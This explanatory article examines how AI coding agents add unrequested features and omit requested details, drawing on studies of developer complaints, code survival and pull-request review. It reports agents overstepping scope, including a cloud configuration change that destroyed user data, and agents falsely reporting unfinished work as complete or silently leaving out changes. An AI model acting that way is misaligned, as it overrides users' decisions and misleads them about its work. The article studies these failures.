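# Unrequested features and missing details in the work of AI coding agents

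## What it means for a coding agent to follow a request

A coding agent is a large language model (a program trained to continue text) that reads and edits files and runs commands to carry out a software task. Examples include Claude Code from Anthropic, Codex from OpenAI and Gemini CLI from Google. The user describes what they want in ordinary language, anything from a small bug fix to a whole website, and the agent returns the changed files with a short message about them.

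Instruction fidelity is how closely the delivered work matches the request, without omissions or additions. A coding agent may add a page or a form that nobody asked for, or leave out a detail that the user spelled out. It can do both in the same piece of work. The software can still run despite these errors, and the agent's closing message may not mention them.

### The model and its harness

A language model on its own produces text and nothing else. It cannot open a file or start a test. The program around it does that, and developers call this program the harness, or sometimes the scaffold. Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues (2026), in *Harness Engineering*, put the relation as a small equation, agent = model + harness, and read the source code of eleven harnesses to see what the second term contains. They describe seven parts:

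- the loop that alternates between model and tools
- the code that assembles the prompt and sends it to the model
- the tools themselves
- the management of memory
- the permission rules
- the coordination of sub-agents, which are further agents that take on a piece of the work
- the extension points where users plug in their own tools and instructions

The parts vary widely in size. Mini-SWE-Agent, a research harness, has about 100 lines of code and gives the model a single tool, a command line, while Claude Code has 43 tools.

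The harness matters for instruction fidelity because the user's words are only part of the text the model receives. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) lists what Codex puts together before the first call to the model: general instructions, tool definitions, the agent's permissions, the user's standing instructions, and the current folder. The user's message comes last. Some standing instructions are in a context file, such as AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, which the harness supplies in every session.

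The user may never have seen many of the other instructions an agent follows. According to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, Claude may follow a rule that the user didn't write, such as one that adds a "Co-Authored-By" line to the end of a commit (a saved set of changes). This very small unrequested addition comes from the harness. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (2026) argues that an update to the harness can change how an agent behaves even when the model stays the same. So when an agent adds something odd, the model may not be the only cause.

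### From request to delivered files

A coding agent reads, plans, edits, checks and reports, though rarely in that order. It may read three files, edit one, run the tests, and go back to reading.

A coding agent runs on a simple loop. *Understanding the Architecture of Coding Agents* (Valente, 2026) presents Ark, a minimal agent built for teaching and research, whose loop takes 18 lines. In each round, the harness sends the model the system prompt (standing instructions on its role, tools and output format), the task, and a record of what has happened so far. The model replies with the name of a tool and the input for it. The harness runs the tool, adds the output to the record, and starts the next round. Ark has five tools, which list files, read a file, search for text, run the tests, and finish.

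The model has to read a project's files early because it starts with no knowledge of the project, and it needs explicit instructions to do so. Valente noticed that Ark's model sometimes proposed changes to files it had never read, and added a line to the system prompt forbidding this.

Planning may be a separate step or text that the model produces as it works. Codex gives the model a tool for writing and updating a task plan. Claude Code has a plan mode, in which the agent explores the project and proposes a plan without editing the source files. In other modes, the agent can start editing before the user has seen any plan, and the permission settings determine how often the user is asked to approve its actions. Manual mode requires the user's approval for every file edit, while another mode allows edits without it.

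The agent edits by writing new files or changing lines in existing ones, then checks its work. Anthropic describes a typical run for a request to fix failing tests, in which the agent runs the tests, reads the errors, finds and reads the relevant files, edits them, and runs the tests again.

The agent's last step is its report to the user, which also ends the turn. In Codex, the model stops requesting tools and writes a message, such as Bolin's example "I added the architecture.md you asked for", and control returns to the user. Anthropic's *Loop engineering* describes ordinary Claude Code sessions as stopping when Claude judges that it has completed the task or needs more context. The model therefore decides when to stop, and the basic loop has no step that checks the finished files against each item in the request.

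### Requirements, additions and omissions

The request is everything the user has asked for in the task, including corrections made along the way. In an example from Bolin's post, a user asks for an architecture diagram in a README file, gets one, and replies that the diagram is missing the bike shed. The first diagram met the request at the time, because the original message didn't mention a bike shed. The reply adds the bike shed to the request, so a second diagram without it would not meet the request.

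A requirement is one checkable item in a request. "Cards fade in on scroll" is a requirement because anyone can scroll the page and see whether the cards fade in, but "make it feel warm" is not one until someone restates it as something a person could check. A single sentence from a user can easily contain four or five requirements.

Users also leave a great deal unsaid. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) separates a developer's instructions, which are what the developer explicitly asks for, from the developer's intentions, which are what the developer actually wants. An agent that followed only the literal words would often deliver something useless. An implied requirement is something the user did not state but that the stated work cannot sensibly do without. The test is whether the requested thing would fail without it, which is much stricter than whether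 the user would probably like it. Most disputes over what counts as unrequested will probably be about what "sensibly" means, and no definition will settle all of them.

An addition is a delivered feature, file or change that the user neither requested nor implied. An omission is a required item that is missing from the delivered work. Either one is silent if the agent does not tell the user about it.

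In a faulty implementation, the agent attempts the right item but the result does not work. If the user wants a search box, building one that returns the wrong products is a faulty implementation, while not building one is an omission. Some cases are harder to classify. An empty function with the right name, for instance, is better treated as an omission, because the agent has written only its name.

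Published categories don't always follow this division. Tang and colleagues do give faulty implementation its own category, separate from overreach, violations of a developer's constraints, and an agent's inaccurate reports on its own work. *Wink* (Nanda, Khan and colleagues, 2026), a study of coding agents at Meta, uses the labels "Unrequested Changes" and "Did Not Follow Instructions". The names suggest additions and omissions, but the second label covers excessive editing as well as omitted details. Comparing figures across such papers therefore requires checking what each label covers.

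### A constructed example: the bakery website

In a hypothetical case, a bakery owner gives a coding agent a brief with ten requirements for a one-page website. Below the requirements, the owner notes that the bakery writes its links in lower case with no file extension, and gives /menu, /about and /blog as examples of the format. In its final message, the agent reports that the site is complete.

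| Requirement | How to check it | In the delivered site? |
|---|---|---|
| Heading text | Compare the wording with the brief | Yes |
| Hero image (the large picture at the top) | Look at the top of the page | Yes |
| Sticky navigation | Scroll, and see whether the bar stays in view | Yes |
| Three-column menu grid | Count the columns on a wide screen | Yes |
| One column below 600 pixels | Narrow the window | Yes |
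| Text at most 65 characters wide | Count the characters in a full line | No |
| Cards that fade in on scroll | Scroll down to the menu | No |
| 200 ms button transition | Move the pointer over a button | No |
| Opening hours | Compare them with the brief | Yes |
| Email link | Click it | Yes |

The agent has met seven requirements and left out three.

The agent's stylesheet doesn't limit the text width, for example, though one line of styling would normally do so. On a wide monitor, paragraphs run right across the window, with lines well past 65 characters. An owner who looks at the site on a phone won't notice the problem, because the narrow screen keeps the lines short.

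The fade-in is missing too. The menu cards are fully visible in their three columns as soon as the page loads, so the page looks finished. If the agent had instead written code that hid each card and then failed to reveal it as the visitor scrolled, the owner would have noticed the blank menu within seconds.

The button transition is the smallest of the three. When a visitor moves the pointer over a button, the colour should change gradually over 200 milliseconds, but in the delivered site it changes at once. The transition is missing, whereas one that lasted 300 milliseconds would have been present but faulty.

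The agent has also built four things the owner did not ask for. Three are new routes (separate pages with their own addresses), which match the three links in the owner's note.

The /menu page repeats the menu on the main page, so if the owner raises the price of a loaf on one page, the other will be out of date.

The /about page needs text about the bakery, but the brief contains none. The model wrote whatever is there now, perhaps a founding year or a family story, and the owner has to read it closely to find out if any of it is true.

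The /blog page needs posts, and a person to keep writing them. The owner never offered to do that.

On a one-page site, the links in a navigation bar can jump to the menu grid and the opening hours further down, so the bar works without any new route. This weakens the fair objection that these pages might be implied requirements because the bar has to lead somewhere. The objection would be much stronger if the owner had asked for a bar with an "About" entry, but the addresses appear in the brief only to show a format.

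The newsletter form is harder to excuse, because nothing in the brief resembles it. It is probably also the most troublesome of the four. It collects visitors' email addresses, which somebody has to store and handle lawfully. If the agent built nothing behind the form, visitors sign up to a list that does not exist. The form also adds a "Subscribe" button, which, like every other button on the site, lacks the 200 ms transition.

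A detail the owner did not mention is an implied requirement, rather than an addition, if a stated requirement fails without it. The viewport tag in the agent's files is an example, though the owner has likely never heard of one. This line makes phone browsers lay out the page at the real width of the screen. Without it, phones typically lay out a page as if for a much wider screen, and the rule for one column below 600 pixels would not take effect.

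All three omissions and all four additions are silent, since the agent mentions none of them in its closing message. If it had mentioned the newsletter form, the form would still be an addition, but the owner could have deleted it the same day. Not counting supporting pieces such as the viewport tag, the site meets seven of ten requirements and contains eleven items, seven of which trace back to the brief. Scoring formulas use counts like these as inputs.

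### Gold plating and traceability

Software engineers had names for both faults long before coding agents existed. Gold plating means adding features or polish beyond what the customer asked for, often in the hope of pleasing them. Barry Boehm, a software engineering researcher, ranked it fifth among his top ten risks for software projects. Cal Poly Humboldt's *A Prioritized Top-Ten List of Software Risk Items* reproduces his list and tentatively dates it to May 1988.

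Missing items are a concern of requirements traceability, the practice of linking each requirement to the design, code and tests that serve it. NASA's *SWE-052*, a rule in the agency's software engineering handbook, requires project managers to maintain these links in both directions. Tracing forward from the requirements reveals missing or incomplete functionality, while tracing back from the code reveals functionality with no requirement behind it, which adds complexity and more places for problems to occur. In an older edition of the handbook, NASA counted both as "holes" in the traceability data and named gold plating as one way that elements with no parent requirement get into a product.

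For the bakery, a reviewer doing the forward trace would find no code to link to the text width, the fade-in or the transition. A reviewer who did only that trace could check all ten requirements without seeing the newsletter form. The backward trace starts from what the agent built, so the reviewer would find the form and the three routes but could miss the fade-in.

NASA also has a procedure for elements with no parent, which it calls orphans. The project team discusses whether each orphan is necessary and, if it is, adds the missing requirement to the project. The viewport tag would easily pass this review. The newsletter form might pass too, but only if someone first asked the owner and the owner wanted one.

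## What developers complain about in real sessions

Professional developers can only complain about the faults they notice, and saved chat logs record many of those complaints. Tang and colleagues gathered 20,574 sessions with coding agents from 1,639 repositories (stored projects with their history of changes) and looked for every point at which a developer corrected the agent or objected to its work.

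### From chat logs to episodes

Most of the logs, 14,789 sessions, come from SpecStory, a tool that saves chats with an agent as text files. They run from September 2024 to April 2026, and most took place in a code editor such as Cursor. The other 5,785 are command-line sessions, in which the developer types to the agent in a terminal. They come from the dataset in *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026), which was built from the logs of developers who had installed a recording tool called Entire. Everyone in either source chose to make their logs public, so the sample leans towards early adopters and open projects.

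GPT-5.4, a language model from OpenAI, read each session as a whole, because an objection may only make sense alongside an earlier instruction. It wrote 29,896 records, each describing a breakdown with quotations. In a second pass, the same model checked whether the quotations in each record supported its claim. The 16,118 records that passed are the study's "episodes".

In about 15% of the discarded records (roughly 2,060), GPT-5.4 had flagged an unrequested action that the developer had not objected to. In another 36% (roughly 4,900), it had flagged a task as never done, although the agent might have done it outside the visible log. Many of these flags are probably wrong, since the model tended to apply its own standards of good behaviour. But discarding them also removes any additions that developers let pass and any omissions that the chat alone cannot prove.

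Two experts read 200 of the surviving records and judged 93% of them to be genuine. They also read 30 whole sessions and scored how completely the method had captured the complaints in them, giving an average of 1.77 out of 2. GPT-5.4 then labelled what went wrong in each episode, the cause, and the damage. On a sample of 100 episodes, its labels matched the experts' agreed labels 82% of the time on average. Agreement was 84% on what went wrong, but 72% on the cause and 64% on the severity of the damage, so the figures on causes and damage are less reliable.

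### The shares

| What went wrong | All episodes | Editor | Command line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent violated an explicit constraint | 38.33% | 32.26% | 49.49% |
| Agent misread what the developer wanted | 26.95% | 28.39% | 24.31% |
| Agent misreported its own work | 22.58% | 20.36% | 26.66% |
| Agent wrote faulty code | 17.82% | 22.89% | 8.49% |
| Agent misdiagnosed the project | 11.56% | 12.78% | 9.30% |
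| Agent overreached | 10.20% | 11.50% | 7.80% |
| Agent ran a malformed command | 2.87% | 2.09% | 4.32% |

The columns add up to more than 100% because about 30% of the episodes have two or more labels. For example, 39% of the overreach episodes are also labeled as misread intent.

These figures are shares of complaints, not the chance that an agent will overreach on a given task. Developers complained about overreach in about 1,640 episodes, or one for every 12 or 13 sessions. This count excludes overreach that drew no complaint.

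In one case of overreach, a developer asked why the second slide of a presentation was in landscape format. The agent took the question as a complaint and changed the aspect ratio of the whole document, but the developer wanted landscape throughout. In other cases, agents given a narrow task added infrastructure that nobody had requested.

Some complaints about unrequested additions appear in other rows of the table. Tang and colleagues describe an agent that turned a minimal database change, allowing empty values in one column, into a full migration workflow. They count this as a violated constraint because the developer had set an explicit limit. Without that limit, the same extra work would probably have counted as overreach. So 10.20% likely understates even the share of complaints that involve additions.

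### Where the omissions went

The table has no row for omissions, so when a developer complains that something is missing, the judge model has to put that episode under another label.

If the developer spelled out the missing item, the omission fits most naturally under violated constraints. The judge's instructions define these as failures to follow an instruction that the developer "stated literally and visibly", and they include required steps as well as prohibitions. A forgotten fade-in would therefore be counted in the same category as running a command that the developer had forbidden. Wink's "Did Not Follow Instructions" label also combines doing too little with doing too much.

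A missing detail that the developer only half stated is more likely to be classified as misread intent. In one session, a developer asked whether the agent could paginate a page of trending memes. The agent built infinite scroll and called it pagination, and the developer had to ask how to get to the next page. As with the bakery's navigation bar, whether the missing page controls count as an omission depends on whether the request implied them.

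Other omissions show up as false reports that the work was complete. One developer asked an agent to confirm, item by item, that a task was complete, and the agent replied that all ten parts were in place. When the developer tried to add an extra IP address, the database returned an error because the column for it did not exist. The published label for this episode records the false report but not the missing column.

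In 27.56% of the false-report episodes, or about 1,000, the agent had also violated a constraint. Tang and colleagues describe these as cases where the agent claims to have met a condition despite a missing artifact or an unmet constraint. This is probably the closest the study comes to counting omissions that an agent reported as finished work, but some of the violated constraints may have been prohibitions. The team has published its labels, with full quotations for projects under permissive licences, so someone could recode at least those episodes for omissions.

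### Causes

The most common cause, at 36.49%, is a failure to follow a clear instruction. The judge model used this label when it had no more specific explanation, so the label mostly restates the problem. The model could not determine a cause in another 26.85% of episodes, so well over half of the complaints have no real explanation.

The more specific causes account for smaller shares. Underspecified requests account for 15.36%, acting before reading enough of the project for 11.11%, and scope overreach for 9.47%. Scope overreach explains very little as a cause because its definition (the agent knew what the developer wanted and did more) is so close to the description of the overreach symptom.

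Context loss, at 4.30%, means that the agent's work conflicts with something established earlier in the conversation. An agent might go back to a visual style the developer had already replaced, or delete a file the developer had asked it to keep. The label covers details lost between turns, so the figure doesn't show that agents rarely lose details overall. If an agent dropped three items from a single long brief, as in the bakery case, the judge model would probably label it a failure to follow instructions.

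### Editor and command line

Command-line sessions are longer than editor sessions, with a median of five user messages compared with three, but they contain fewer complaints per message. There are about 5 complaint episodes per 100 messages on the command line and 13 in an editor. About half of the command-line episodes involve a violated constraint. Editor users complain more about faulty code and somewhat more about overreach.

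This fits how people use the two settings. Developers working in an editor tend to work alongside the agent in small steps, while command-line users hand over larger tasks, often with rules attached. However, the two groups use different agents for different work, which could produce the same pattern. Tang and colleagues repeated the comparison using only SpecStory's logs and found differences in the same directions, with violated constraints at 44.75% on the command line. The recording tool therefore can't be the whole explanation, but the choice of agent still could be.

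### What the episodes cost, and who fixed them

In 90.50% of episodes, the developer lost time or trust but the project suffered no damage. Another 8.44% caused damage that was easy to reverse. Only 11 episodes caused damage that was hard to reverse. In one of them, the developer said an agent's changes to a cloud configuration had destroyed user data.

The log shows a fix in only 1,504 episodes (9.33%). In 91.49% of these, the agent made the fix after the developer objected. The developer took over in 5.52%, and the agent corrected itself unprompted in 2.99%. The last figure probably understates how often agents catch their own errors, because an episode enters the data only if it contains a visible objection, so mistakes that an agent corrects before anyone complains are mostly missing.

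Developers took over more often after overreach, in 13.33% of resolved cases. Tang and colleagues suggest that clicking an undo button is easier than describing a rollback to the agent. Undoing changes can't add a missing feature, so the developer must either ask again or write it.

Complaints also cluster by project. The chance of an episode in a project's next session was 52% after a session with at least one, compared with 34% after a session with none.

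### The trend to April 2026

Between February 2025 and April 2026, episodes fell by roughly 0.8 per 100 user messages each month. Overreach, faulty code and wrong diagnoses made up a shrinking share of the complaints, while the share of violated constraints and false reports grew. Because the total fell, the growing share of violations doesn't necessarily mean that they became more frequent in absolute terms.

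Command-line sessions are concentrated in the later months, and they have fewer complaints per message but larger shares of violated constraints and false reports. Part of the trend could come from developers moving to the command line. When Tang and colleagues checked each setting separately, the growth in violated constraints was statistically significant in both. The fall in overreach was significant only in editors, and the growth in false reports was not significant in either.

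So the best-supported change is the increase in violated constraints. Complaints about a missing detail that the developer had spelled out would usually fall in this category, but it mixes too many kinds of complaint to show whether omissions grew too.

### Faults that nobody mentions

If the bakery owner likes the finished site and closes the session, the log will contain no episodes, even if the site has faults. Tang and colleagues exclude such cases by design. They note that this misses some problems more than others, because developers tend to object to overreach and broken rules but may fix a small bug themselves without mentioning it. Omissions are probably undercounted most, because there is nothing on the screen to object to. The study therefore can't show whether agents add unrequested features more often than they leave things out.

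Even the number of visible complaints depends heavily on what counts as one. Baumann and colleagues labelled individual prompts and found that users push back after about 46% of them in Claude Code sessions. Across all agents, the rate reached 74% for work on user interfaces, such as the bakery site. Both rates are far above the 5 episodes per 100 messages on the command line, even though most of those command-line sessions come from an earlier release of the same dataset. Much of the gap comes from the definitions. Pushback includes users changing their minds, which is not the agent's fault, whereas one episode can cover several messages and the episode count leaves out doubtful cases.

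### How much of the code developers keep

Developers can delete an agent's code without complaining about it, so changes to the code can reveal objections that don't appear in the chat. Baumann and colleagues replayed every edit the agents made and compared the result, line by line, with what the developer committed. In their September 2026 release, 59.4% of the lines that agents wrote reached a commit, and developers deleted 29.8%. The agent or the developer overwrote the rest.

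In 92 of 100 manually checked deletions, the code did not come back in any form, so most deleted code is discarded rather than moved or reworded.

Survival was 44.3% in the April release. The dataset more than tripled between the two releases, and the share of sessions using Claude Code fell from 85% to 69%, so the increase may be due as much to the new sample as to better agents.

The 29.8% can't be treated as a measure of unrequested additions, because some of those lines were surely faulty attempts at things the developer wanted, or experiments that had served their purpose. It also misses additions that nobody notices. If the owner commits the bakery site as it stands, every line of the newsletter form counts as a success. The survival rate is higher in sessions where the agent writes practically all the code (65.0%) than in sessions where human and agent share the writing (55.9%), and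 Baumann and colleagues acknowledge that less scrutiny could explain this. Omissions cannot affect the 29.8% directly, because an agent that leaves out the fade-in writes no lines for anyone to delete.

How long code survives after it joins a project is also hard to interpret, because the result depends on how the code is counted. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (2026) compares human code with code by Devin, a coding agent. Devin's code lasts slightly longer than human code when each line is counted once, but it is about 1.6 times as likely to be modified at any moment when code is counted in blocks.

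### What reviewers remove

Many projects require changes to go through a pull request, a proposal that other developers can review before merging it into the main code. Reviewers can ask for unrequested features to be removed, so their comments should contain some evidence about these additions.

In *Understanding Dominant Themes in Reviewing Agentic AI-authored Code*, Haider and Zimmermann (2026) used a language model to sort 19,007 review comments on agents' pull requests. About 10% concerned undoing or reverting a change, and 14% concerned restructuring, simplification or redundant code. Haider and Zimmermann call changes that do not serve the purpose of the pull request "agentic noise". However, their categories also include comments that do not reject a feature, such as a request to merge two duplicate functions. The model's labels matched a human's only 79% of the time.

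Agents seem more likely than humans to combine several purposes in one pull request. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (2025) compares 567 pull requests made with Claude Code with 567 made by humans. In a sample of the agent's pull requests, 39.9% served several purposes, against 12.2% for humans. But the most common combination was a new feature with tests, and many projects expect tests. The agent's initial submissions also added more lines, a median of 48 against 24. A much larger comparison, *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment* (2026), found almost no difference in total lines changed (90 against 88), so it's unclear whether agents' pull requests are generally larger.

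Reviewers may prefer performance fixes that replace code to ones that mostly add it. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) reports that deletions make up a larger share of the changed lines in merged fixes than in rejected ones. In one rejected fix, Codex added 48 lines and deleted 9 to set up caching for an online shop. In a merged fix of similar size for a different project, it added 32 and deleted 30. The link between deletions and merging is only a correlation, and the rejected fix may have had other faults.

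There is also some evidence that agents leave work out. Of the 475 Claude Code pull requests that projects merged, 214 changed between submission and merging. Of those revisions, 15.4% added features and 16.4% changed tests. In one case, the agent had built only the basics of a review tool, and the revision added support for multi-line comments. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* classes this as a gap in the agent's work, but pull requests rarely include the developer's original instructions, so the feature may have been a later idea. The study has no category for features that reviewers removed.

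The bigger problem is that reviewers often reject pull requests without explaining why. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* found no comment on 64.1% of the rejected agent pull requests, and *Why Agentic-PRs Get Rejected* (2026) found no clear feedback on 67.9% in its own sample. Accepted pull requests often have no review comments either. *Are We All Using Agents the Same Way?* (2026) found them on only 1,501 of 6,819 accepted agent pull requests, or 22%.

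Agents' work can also need fixing after it is merged. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) followed 6,774 merged agent pull requests and found that the odds of a later fix were 1.62 times those for human pull requests in the same projects. At the time of merging, the agent pull requests that later needed a fix looked nearly the same as the rest.

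## How gaps and examples in a request turn into features

More than a quarter of the complaints that Tang and colleagues collected involve an agent misreading what the developer wanted. A misreading can become a finished feature, as in the bakery case, where the owner typed three short addresses to show a format and the agent delivered three pages.

### From example links to pages

A gap or example in a request probably becomes a feature in four steps. The request leaves something open or gives an example, the model picks a plausible reading, the agent builds it, and the agent doesn't mention the guess in its closing message.

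The bakery's note doesn't make clear why the owner typed an address such as /about. The owner may have meant it as a sample of the format or as a request for that page. The page may also already exist, since the note describes how the bakery writes its links now. If the bakery has an older site with a real /about page, the agent has written a second one with invented text.

The rest of the brief makes it much more likely that the addresses are samples. The owner asked for a one-page website, and none of the ten requirements mentions another page. A careful reader could work this out without asking the owner.

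The agent had some reason to read the request this way, though. Links on a one-page site mostly jump to another part of the same page, so a rule about writing page addresses would have almost no use there, and building the pages gives it one. People tend to assume that an instruction has a purpose, and a model trained on human writing may well do the same. The three words also look like a navigation bar, because many small-business sites have a menu, an "About" page and a blog.

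The harness passes the brief on as ordinary text, without labelling which lines are requirements and which are examples, so the model has to infer the difference from the wording. If it mistakes an example for a requirement and writes "create /about" in a plan, the harness sends that plan back to it in every later round, and the guess looks like any other item on the list. The agent may even test the page, find that it loads, and count that as progress.

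At the end, the agent could still write, "I treated the three addresses in your note as pages, so you can delete those pages if the addresses were only examples." The pages would still be additions, but the owner would know about them. The basic loop doesn't require the agent to disclose this.

No published study appears to have tested how often agents turn example links like these into pages, so this account is an inference from how coding agents work. A simple experiment would be to give agents the same brief with and without the sample addresses and count the extra pages.

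### Four routes to an unrequested feature

An agent can add an unrequested feature because it reads an example as a requirement, fills a gap in the request with common practice, takes a question as permission to edit, or treats a narrow task as a broad one. Some of these causes have stronger evidence than others.

Examples are the least studied. The same mistake could happen with sample data. A shop owner who describes a card for a "blue mug" to explain a layout could get a shop that sells a blue mug. An agent could also make the opposite mistake. If the bakery owner had asked for "practical details such as the opening hours", the agent might have taken the hours as only an illustration and left them out.

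The bakery's newsletter form shows how an agent might fill a gap by following common practice. Small-business sites often have one, and a model trained on many such sites will tend to include one too. Agents have to fill some gaps, because no brief specifies every file name and margin. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, agents are expected to fill in details that instructions leave out, while carefully controlling the effects on the outside world. There is direct evidence that agents fill gaps without asking. It is reasonable to infer that they take whole features from common practice, but a session log can't show where an idea came from.

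In at least one clear case, a coding agent treated a question as permission to make a change. A developer in Tang and colleagues' study asked why a slide was in landscape format, and the agent changed the document's aspect ratio. People also interpret questions this way, since "Why is the window open?" is often a request to close it. In software, however, answering a question and making an edit are very different work, and a developer who is trying to understand a project may ask dozens of questions without wanting any edits. The study has no separate label for this mistake, so its frequency is unknown.

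The same study also has direct evidence of narrow tasks that grew, such as the change to one database column that became a full migration workflow. But the logs show what the agent did, and the misreading is again an inference, because an agent may understand a task and still do more than requested. Most of the overreach episodes aren't labeled as misread intent, so misreading may explain fewer than half of them.

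Two routes can also combine in one feature. The bakery's /about page probably got its address from the owner's example and its founding year from what such pages usually contain.

### A ticket with a missing decision

One developer built a small test of what agents do when a request leaves out a decision. The test project has two queues, one for returns and one for warehouse orders, that use the same code to interpret priorities. The agent receives a ticket (a written work request) to add an "expedite" option.

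The developer made three versions of the project with the same arrangement of code and different evidence about where the option belongs:

- In one version, the ticket and a policy file limit it to returns, so the agent should change only the returns code.
- In another, they approve it for the whole platform, so the agent should change the shared code.
- In the last, neither the ticket nor the project settles the matter. The correct response under the test's rules is to ask one question about it and stop.

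When the evidence settled which change was right, the agents made that change in every run. Two Codex setups, one with GPT-5.5 and one with the smaller GPT-5.4-mini, did so in all 12 of their runs. A later setup, Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 5, did so in all six of its runs.

Each of the three setups attempted the version with the evidence missing three times. In five of the nine runs, the agent asked and stopped. In the other four, it guessed without asking, changing the returns code in two runs and the shared code in the other two. All four changes passed every available test, because the tests only checked that the existing priorities still worked.

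The Claude Code setup asked in all three runs, and each Codex setup asked in one of three. The developer points out that these results don't rank the models, because the harness, the prompt and the permissions changed along with the model. Three runs per setup are also far too few to distinguish consistent behavior from chance.

The nine runs show that an agent can guess even when asking is easy, since every prompt in this part of the test told the agent to use a question tool if an important ambiguity stood in the way. A typical user's request contains no such reminder. Because all nine runs used one hand-built ticket, they can't show how often agents guess in ordinary work.

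The developer also describes asking first as the policy chosen for this test, not as the right policy everywhere. In the five runs where the agent asked, the feature was left unfinished because nobody answered. Under the test's scoring, an agent that built one version and clearly explained its guess would have failed, as would one that didn't disclose its guess.

In all four guesses, the agents built the option the ticket asked for but made up how widely it should apply, so these aren't invented features either. This is closer to reading a narrow task as a broad one, but the mistake can also go the other way. If the company wants the option everywhere, the agent that changed only the returns code has delivered too little, so an agent that always chose the smallest change would still get some tickets wrong.

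The bakery brief is different because the owner asks for a "one-page website", which implies "build no other pages" without saying it. The developer calls this an inferable boundary. Requests like this are probably more common than tickets that specify everything or nothing, but the developer hasn't tested one yet.

### How much initiative users want

People who use coding agents disagree about how much an agent should do without being asked. Some think users leave obvious needs unstated and want the agent to meet them. Others think unrequested work adds to review time and takes decisions away from the user.

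The argument for initiative starts from how people write requests. Sarkar and Drosos (2025), in *Vibe coding*, analysed about eight and a half hours of video in which programmers built software mainly by conversing with a model. The programmers' prompts mixed vague directions with detailed technical specifications. An agent that did only what the vague parts stated would deliver very little. The programmers also worked in short cycles of prompting the model, scanning the code, trying out the application and prompting again. In such a cycle, a wrong guess may waste only a few minutes, and seeing it may help the user decide what they want.

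That analysis covers only five videos, which Sarkar and Drosos chose partly because the programmers talked through their work. Such programmers are likely to notice when the agent does something unexpected, but the bakery owner may not, and none of the videos shows a user without programming experience. The term "vibe coding" comes from a post by the computer scientist Andrej Karpathy, who wrote that he accepted every change and no longer read the diffs (the lists of changed lines). When a user works like that, each guess the agent makes becomes part of the software.

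The argument for restraint is that somebody has to read, test and maintain whatever the agent adds. Even a good addition takes review time that the user didn't choose to spend. Some additions also settle questions the user should decide, such as whether a bakery should collect its customers' email addresses.

A user can ask for a missing feature with one more message, but only if they can tell that something is missing. The bakery owner couldn't have asked for a viewport tag without knowing that it exists. An agent therefore shouldn't always do less. Whether it should add something often depends on the particular addition, and three small cases lead to three different answers.

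Suppose the owner asks for a contact form with a required email address. A visitor mistypes the address and presses "Send", and nothing happens. The visitor gives up, and the bakery never gets the message. An error message is therefore an implied requirement. Browsers can show a basic one if the code marks the field as a required email address, which takes a few words. Asking the owner for permission would take longer than adding the message, so the agent is clearly justified in adding it on its own initiative, though the same reasoning wouldn't justify a set of animated warning boxes.

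An extra route, such as an "About" page, is the opposite case because the requested site works without it. Many bakeries would like one, and this owner may too, but an owner who wants the page can ask for it in a sentence. If the agent builds it unasked, the owner has to check the invented text. The agent can get most of the benefit of taking initiative by offering the page in its closing message instead of building it.

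A new dependency, meaning a package of other people's code that the project relies on, is the hardest of the three to judge. An agent can install one with a single command. To make the bakery's cards fade in, the agent could write a few lines of its own or install an animation library, and the visitor would see much the same effect either way. The library looks legitimate because a reviewer can trace it back to a requirement in the brief. But the fade-in doesn't need the library, so by the test for implied requirements it is an addition, and it brings updates, licence terms and possible security problems.

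Other dependencies pass that test easily. If the bakery wanted to take card payments, writing the payment code from scratch would be reckless, and any sensible solution would use the payment company's own library. Many packages fall in between, saving an hour at first but adding an hour of work later.

Whether an agent should ask before making a choice also depends on the user. A professional developer may have firm views on new packages and want to approve each one. The bakery owner would learn nothing from a question about animation libraries and would have to trust the agent's answer anyway, so the best default is probably the solution that leaves the least to maintain.

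### The developers' published norms

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish documents on how they want their models to behave. Neither company wants a model that follows only the literal words of a request, or one that acts freely on its own idea of what the user wants.

Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, January 2026) says Claude should interpret a request "neither too literally nor too liberally". A user who asks for a word that means "happy" may want several options, so a single word could be too literal an answer. A user who wants an essay to flow better probably doesn't want new content.

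They also separate the immediate request from the goal behind it. A user who asks Claude to fix one bug probably wants the whole program to work, so Claude should point out other bugs it notices but not necessarily fix them. This rule is useful for unrequested features too, because the agent can share what it noticed and let the user decide. However, the words "not necessarily" mean that an agent could fix a second bug without breaking the rule.

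Some preferences are so obvious that users wouldn't think to mention them. Askell and colleagues give the example of staying in the programming language the user already uses. Wanting the error message on a contact form is probably another. But a user who has kept a project small may also have an unstated preference against adding a new dependency.

Askell and colleagues warn Claude against assuming too much about what the user "really" wants, and tell it to ask when a request is genuinely ambiguous. They don't define "genuinely", which fits their general preference for good judgment over fixed rules. They acknowledge that this preference makes behaviour harder to predict and evaluate. No one can prove, for example, that the newsletter form breaks a specific line in the document. They also don't treat doing less as automatically safe, because an unhelpful answer has downsides too.

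According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the September 2025 version of its Model Spec added a principle that an agent should act within an agreed scope, like a consultant with a contract. The user has to agree to the agent's actions, its intermediate goals and the costs, but the agreement can be implicit. The principle doesn't settle what a user has implicitly agreed to, which is the difficult part of the bakery case. In the October 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) asked the model to consider which of its actions depend on assumptions about the user's intent, and to ask questions where appropriate.

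The latest version of OpenAI's Model Spec came out on 29 October 2026. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models increasingly need to use judgment in situations that their instructions don't cover, while staying faithful to human intent and oversight. In a passage quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI argues that a model that follows instructions only literally is least useful in situations its users didn't anticipate, but that one that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" replaces the user's judgment with its own.

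OpenAI lets the model infer a preference if the user can see and correct the inference. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) describes an example in which a person wants help comparing job offers. Under this rule, the model may take into account that the person once mentioned wanting predictable hours. In the bakery case, the agent could act on its reading of the note but would have to tell the user about it.

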